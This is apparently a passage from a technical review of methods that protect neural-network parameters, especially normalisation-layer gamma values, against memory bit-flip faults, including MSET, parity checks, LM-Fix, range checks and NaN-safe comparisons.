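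#### Hiding the protection in unimportant bits

The lowest mantissa bits matter so little that they can be used to protect more important bits. In a method called MSET, Ahmadilivani and colleagues overwrite the two lowest bits of each parameter with copies of its top exponent bit, then take a majority vote of the three bits before using the parameter. The method needs no extra memory. They applied it to all the parameters of two small vision transformers, explicitly including the normalisation layers.

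For a γ between 1 and 2, MSET blocks the bit flip that produces NaN, but it introduces a small rounding error. The top exponent bit of any number below 2 is 0, so both copies are 0 and storing them moves the number towards zero, by at most 0.3% in FP16.

Without protection, accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁸, or about two flips in the FP32 version of either network. SECDED kept accuracy high up to 10⁻⁵, MSET kept the networks usable at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the two together worked up to 10⁻⁴.

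MSET's three copies of one bit do better than SECDED, which covers every bit, because SECDED fails when two flips land anywhere in the same word. MSET fails to protect the top exponent bit only when two of its three copies flip. At an error rate of 10⁻⁴, about 72 of the 2.8 million 64-bit words in the FP32 network would contain two flips. If those flips stay in place, about four top exponent bits would be wrong, compared with an expected 0.17 under MSET. This comparison assumes that the program carries on after a double error, but a real system could stop and reload the parameters instead.

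*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) uses only the lowest bit of each parameter for error detection. The method sets this parity bit so that the parameter contains an even number of 1s. If a parameter later has an odd number of 1s, the software replaces it with zero. This preserved accuracy in nine vision transformers up to an error rate of about 10⁻⁵. The tests did not include flips of bit 30, although the parity check would detect them.

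Replacing a faulty parameter with zero works because most weights are close to zero, but γ usually isn't. Setting one γ to zero removes a feature from the layer's output, which is far better than NaN but worse than many of the faults that trigger the replacement. A mantissa flip changes a γ of 1.3 by at most 0.5, while zeroing it changes it by 1.3. A better rule for γ would be to replace the faulty value with 1, or with a copy if there is one.

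Hidden codes can also be much stronger than parity. *SANAI* (2026) embeds its check bits in the 8-bit integer weights of language models. At an error rate of 8%, the protected Qwen2.5-7B kept a perplexity of 8.32, while the unprotected model reached the test's ceiling of a million. These results do not cover a γ kept in floating point.

### Testing the whole model for faults

Software can check that the model still behaves as it should instead of checking each number. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed test text through a language model, generates one token, and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference. Any difference means something has changed. The software runs the test after each response, before the user sees it.

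The researchers injected 500,000 single bit flips into each of ten models. Tests with longer texts detected more of the flips, because more of the calculation depended on the faulty parameter, but took more time.

| Length of test text | Flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–29% |

They measured the time against responses of up to 200 tokens, so the relative overhead would be higher for short responses. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and did not noticeably change perplexity.

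To repair a fault, LM-Fix clears the cache, finds the damaged layer, and then finds the damaged rows and columns of its weight matrix. It recovers the original values by solving linear equations built from stored reference outputs. The method uses 1.9 to 5% more memory, can restore up to 50 parameters per layer, and is over 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

The test should detect a serious fault in γ, since the test text passes through every normalisation layer. But Tahmasivand and colleagues give no separate figure for γ, and random injection would hardly have tested it. About one parameter in 18,000 in Llama 3.2 1B is a γ, so only about 27 of the 500,000 flips would have hit one. The repair method relies on rows and columns, which a vector of γ doesn't have, so γ would need a different method. Keeping two extra copies of γ would be enough, and would also fill the gap in *Rotated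 Robustness*, which likewise protects only the linear layers.

The test can also pass while the KV cache still holds wrong values, if a γ was faulty when the model processed the prompt and software has since reloaded that γ.

### Range checks on stored γ

When γ normally lies in a narrow range, a range check can reveal a serious fault without a full copy. In the unpruned U-Net, every γ lay between 0.1 and 2. The table shows which bit flips a check against these limits would catch in an FP32 γ of 1.3. These results are derived from the number format, not measured.

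| Flipped bit | New value | Outside 0.1 to 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (the sign) | −1.3 | yes |
| 30 | NaN | yes, if the check handles NaN |
| 26 to 29 | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ to 0.005 | yes |
| 25 | 0.08 | yes |
| 24 | 0.33 | no |
| 23 | 0.65 | no |
| 0 to 22 | 1.05 to 1.8 | no |

The check catches flips in only 7 of the 32 positions, but flips in the other 25 change this γ by at most a factor of four. It requires two stored limits per layer and two comparisons per γ. The limits have to come from the trained values because the range of γ differs between networks and between layers of the same network. In the pruned U-Net, a limit of 2 would have rejected correct values in the seventh normalisation layer.

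#### How NaN passes a comparison

The obvious way to write the check is

if γ < 0.1 or γ > 2, replace γ

This misses the most dangerous fault in the table. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so it stays, just as it passes through ReLU. The check works if it states what a good value looks like instead:

unless γ ≥ 0.1 and γ ≤ 2, replace γ

The two versions are equivalent for ordinary numbers. For NaN, the comparisons in the second version are also false, but the software then replaces the value. Some compiler settings let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, and it may then turn the second version into the first.

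Comparing the raw bits as unsigned integers avoids the problem. Positive floating-point numbers have the same order as their bit patterns, with infinity and NaN above the finite numbers. Negative numbers come higher still because their top bit is 1. A single test for bits above the pattern for 2 therefore catches huge values, infinity, NaN and negative numbers.

As described, LM-Fix's comparison detects NaN because it tests whether the output is *not equal* to the reference, which is true when the output is NaN. A test for whether the difference exceeded a tolerance would miss NaN.

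*RangeGuard* (2026) builds a range check into the memory system. It gives each value a short label identifying its range and stores the labels in the space that graphics memory already sets aside for error correction. With this protection, Llama-3.2-1B, which can lose much of its accuracy to one badly placed flip, kept working normally up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶ and lost only a little accuracy at 10⁻⁵. The results cover the whole model rather than γ alone, but labelling each value separately avoids the need for one range that suits both γ and the much smaller weights.

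### Limits on activations

Software can also limit the values computed from the parameters instead of protecting the parameters themselves. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe three such methods. ClipAct suppresses abnormally large activations, Ranger restricts the range of values in selected layers, and FitAct learns a separate limit for each neuron, which adds about 6% to training time.

In their companion study, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues instead trained the U-Net with activation functions whose outputs are bounded. Sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1 along a smooth curve, and hard sigmoid approximates that curve with straight lines. If a bit flip changes a γ of 0.5 to 10³⁸, the channel's activations all end up at or near 0 or 1. The channel loses most of its information, but the next layer still receives numbers of ordinary size.

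Both functions reduced the average error rate but made the network less accurate. Sigmoid also made it extremely slow on the target hardware.

| Activation function | Overlap with true labels, FP32 | Overlap, pruned and 8-bit | Images per second | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 94.71% | 94.47% | 22.68 | 0.29 J |
| Hard sigmoid | 92.02% | 91.80% | 19.83 | 0.35 J |
| Sigmoid | 93.32% | 90.67% | 0.59 | 9.73 J |

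Sigmoid was slow because the accelerator did not support it, so an ordinary processor core had to compute it. Hard sigmoid is more practical, but its overlap drops more on rare classes than on average. Its overlap for road markings in FP32 was 83.43%, compared with 87.99% for ReLU. The bounded networks also needed 1,000 passes through the training data instead of 200.

NaN can still get past these limits. The sigmoid of NaN is NaN, and the rule "if x > 1, set x to 1" leaves NaN unchanged. Functions that return the smaller of two numbers vary in how they handle NaN. If one input is NaN, C's `fmin` returns the other number, while NumPy's `minimum` returns NaN. Two programs that appear to apply the same limit can therefore produce different results after the same flip.

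The study does not describe how its software handled NaN, but the results suggest that NaN passed through the bounded activation functions. In the middle of the pruned networks with these functions, almost all the errors from flips of the top exponent bit came from parameters between 1 and 2. Bounded activations and a range check on γ therefore complement each other. The activation function limits the huge finite numbers produced by faulty weights and biases, while the range check can remove a NaN in γ before the layer multiplies by it.
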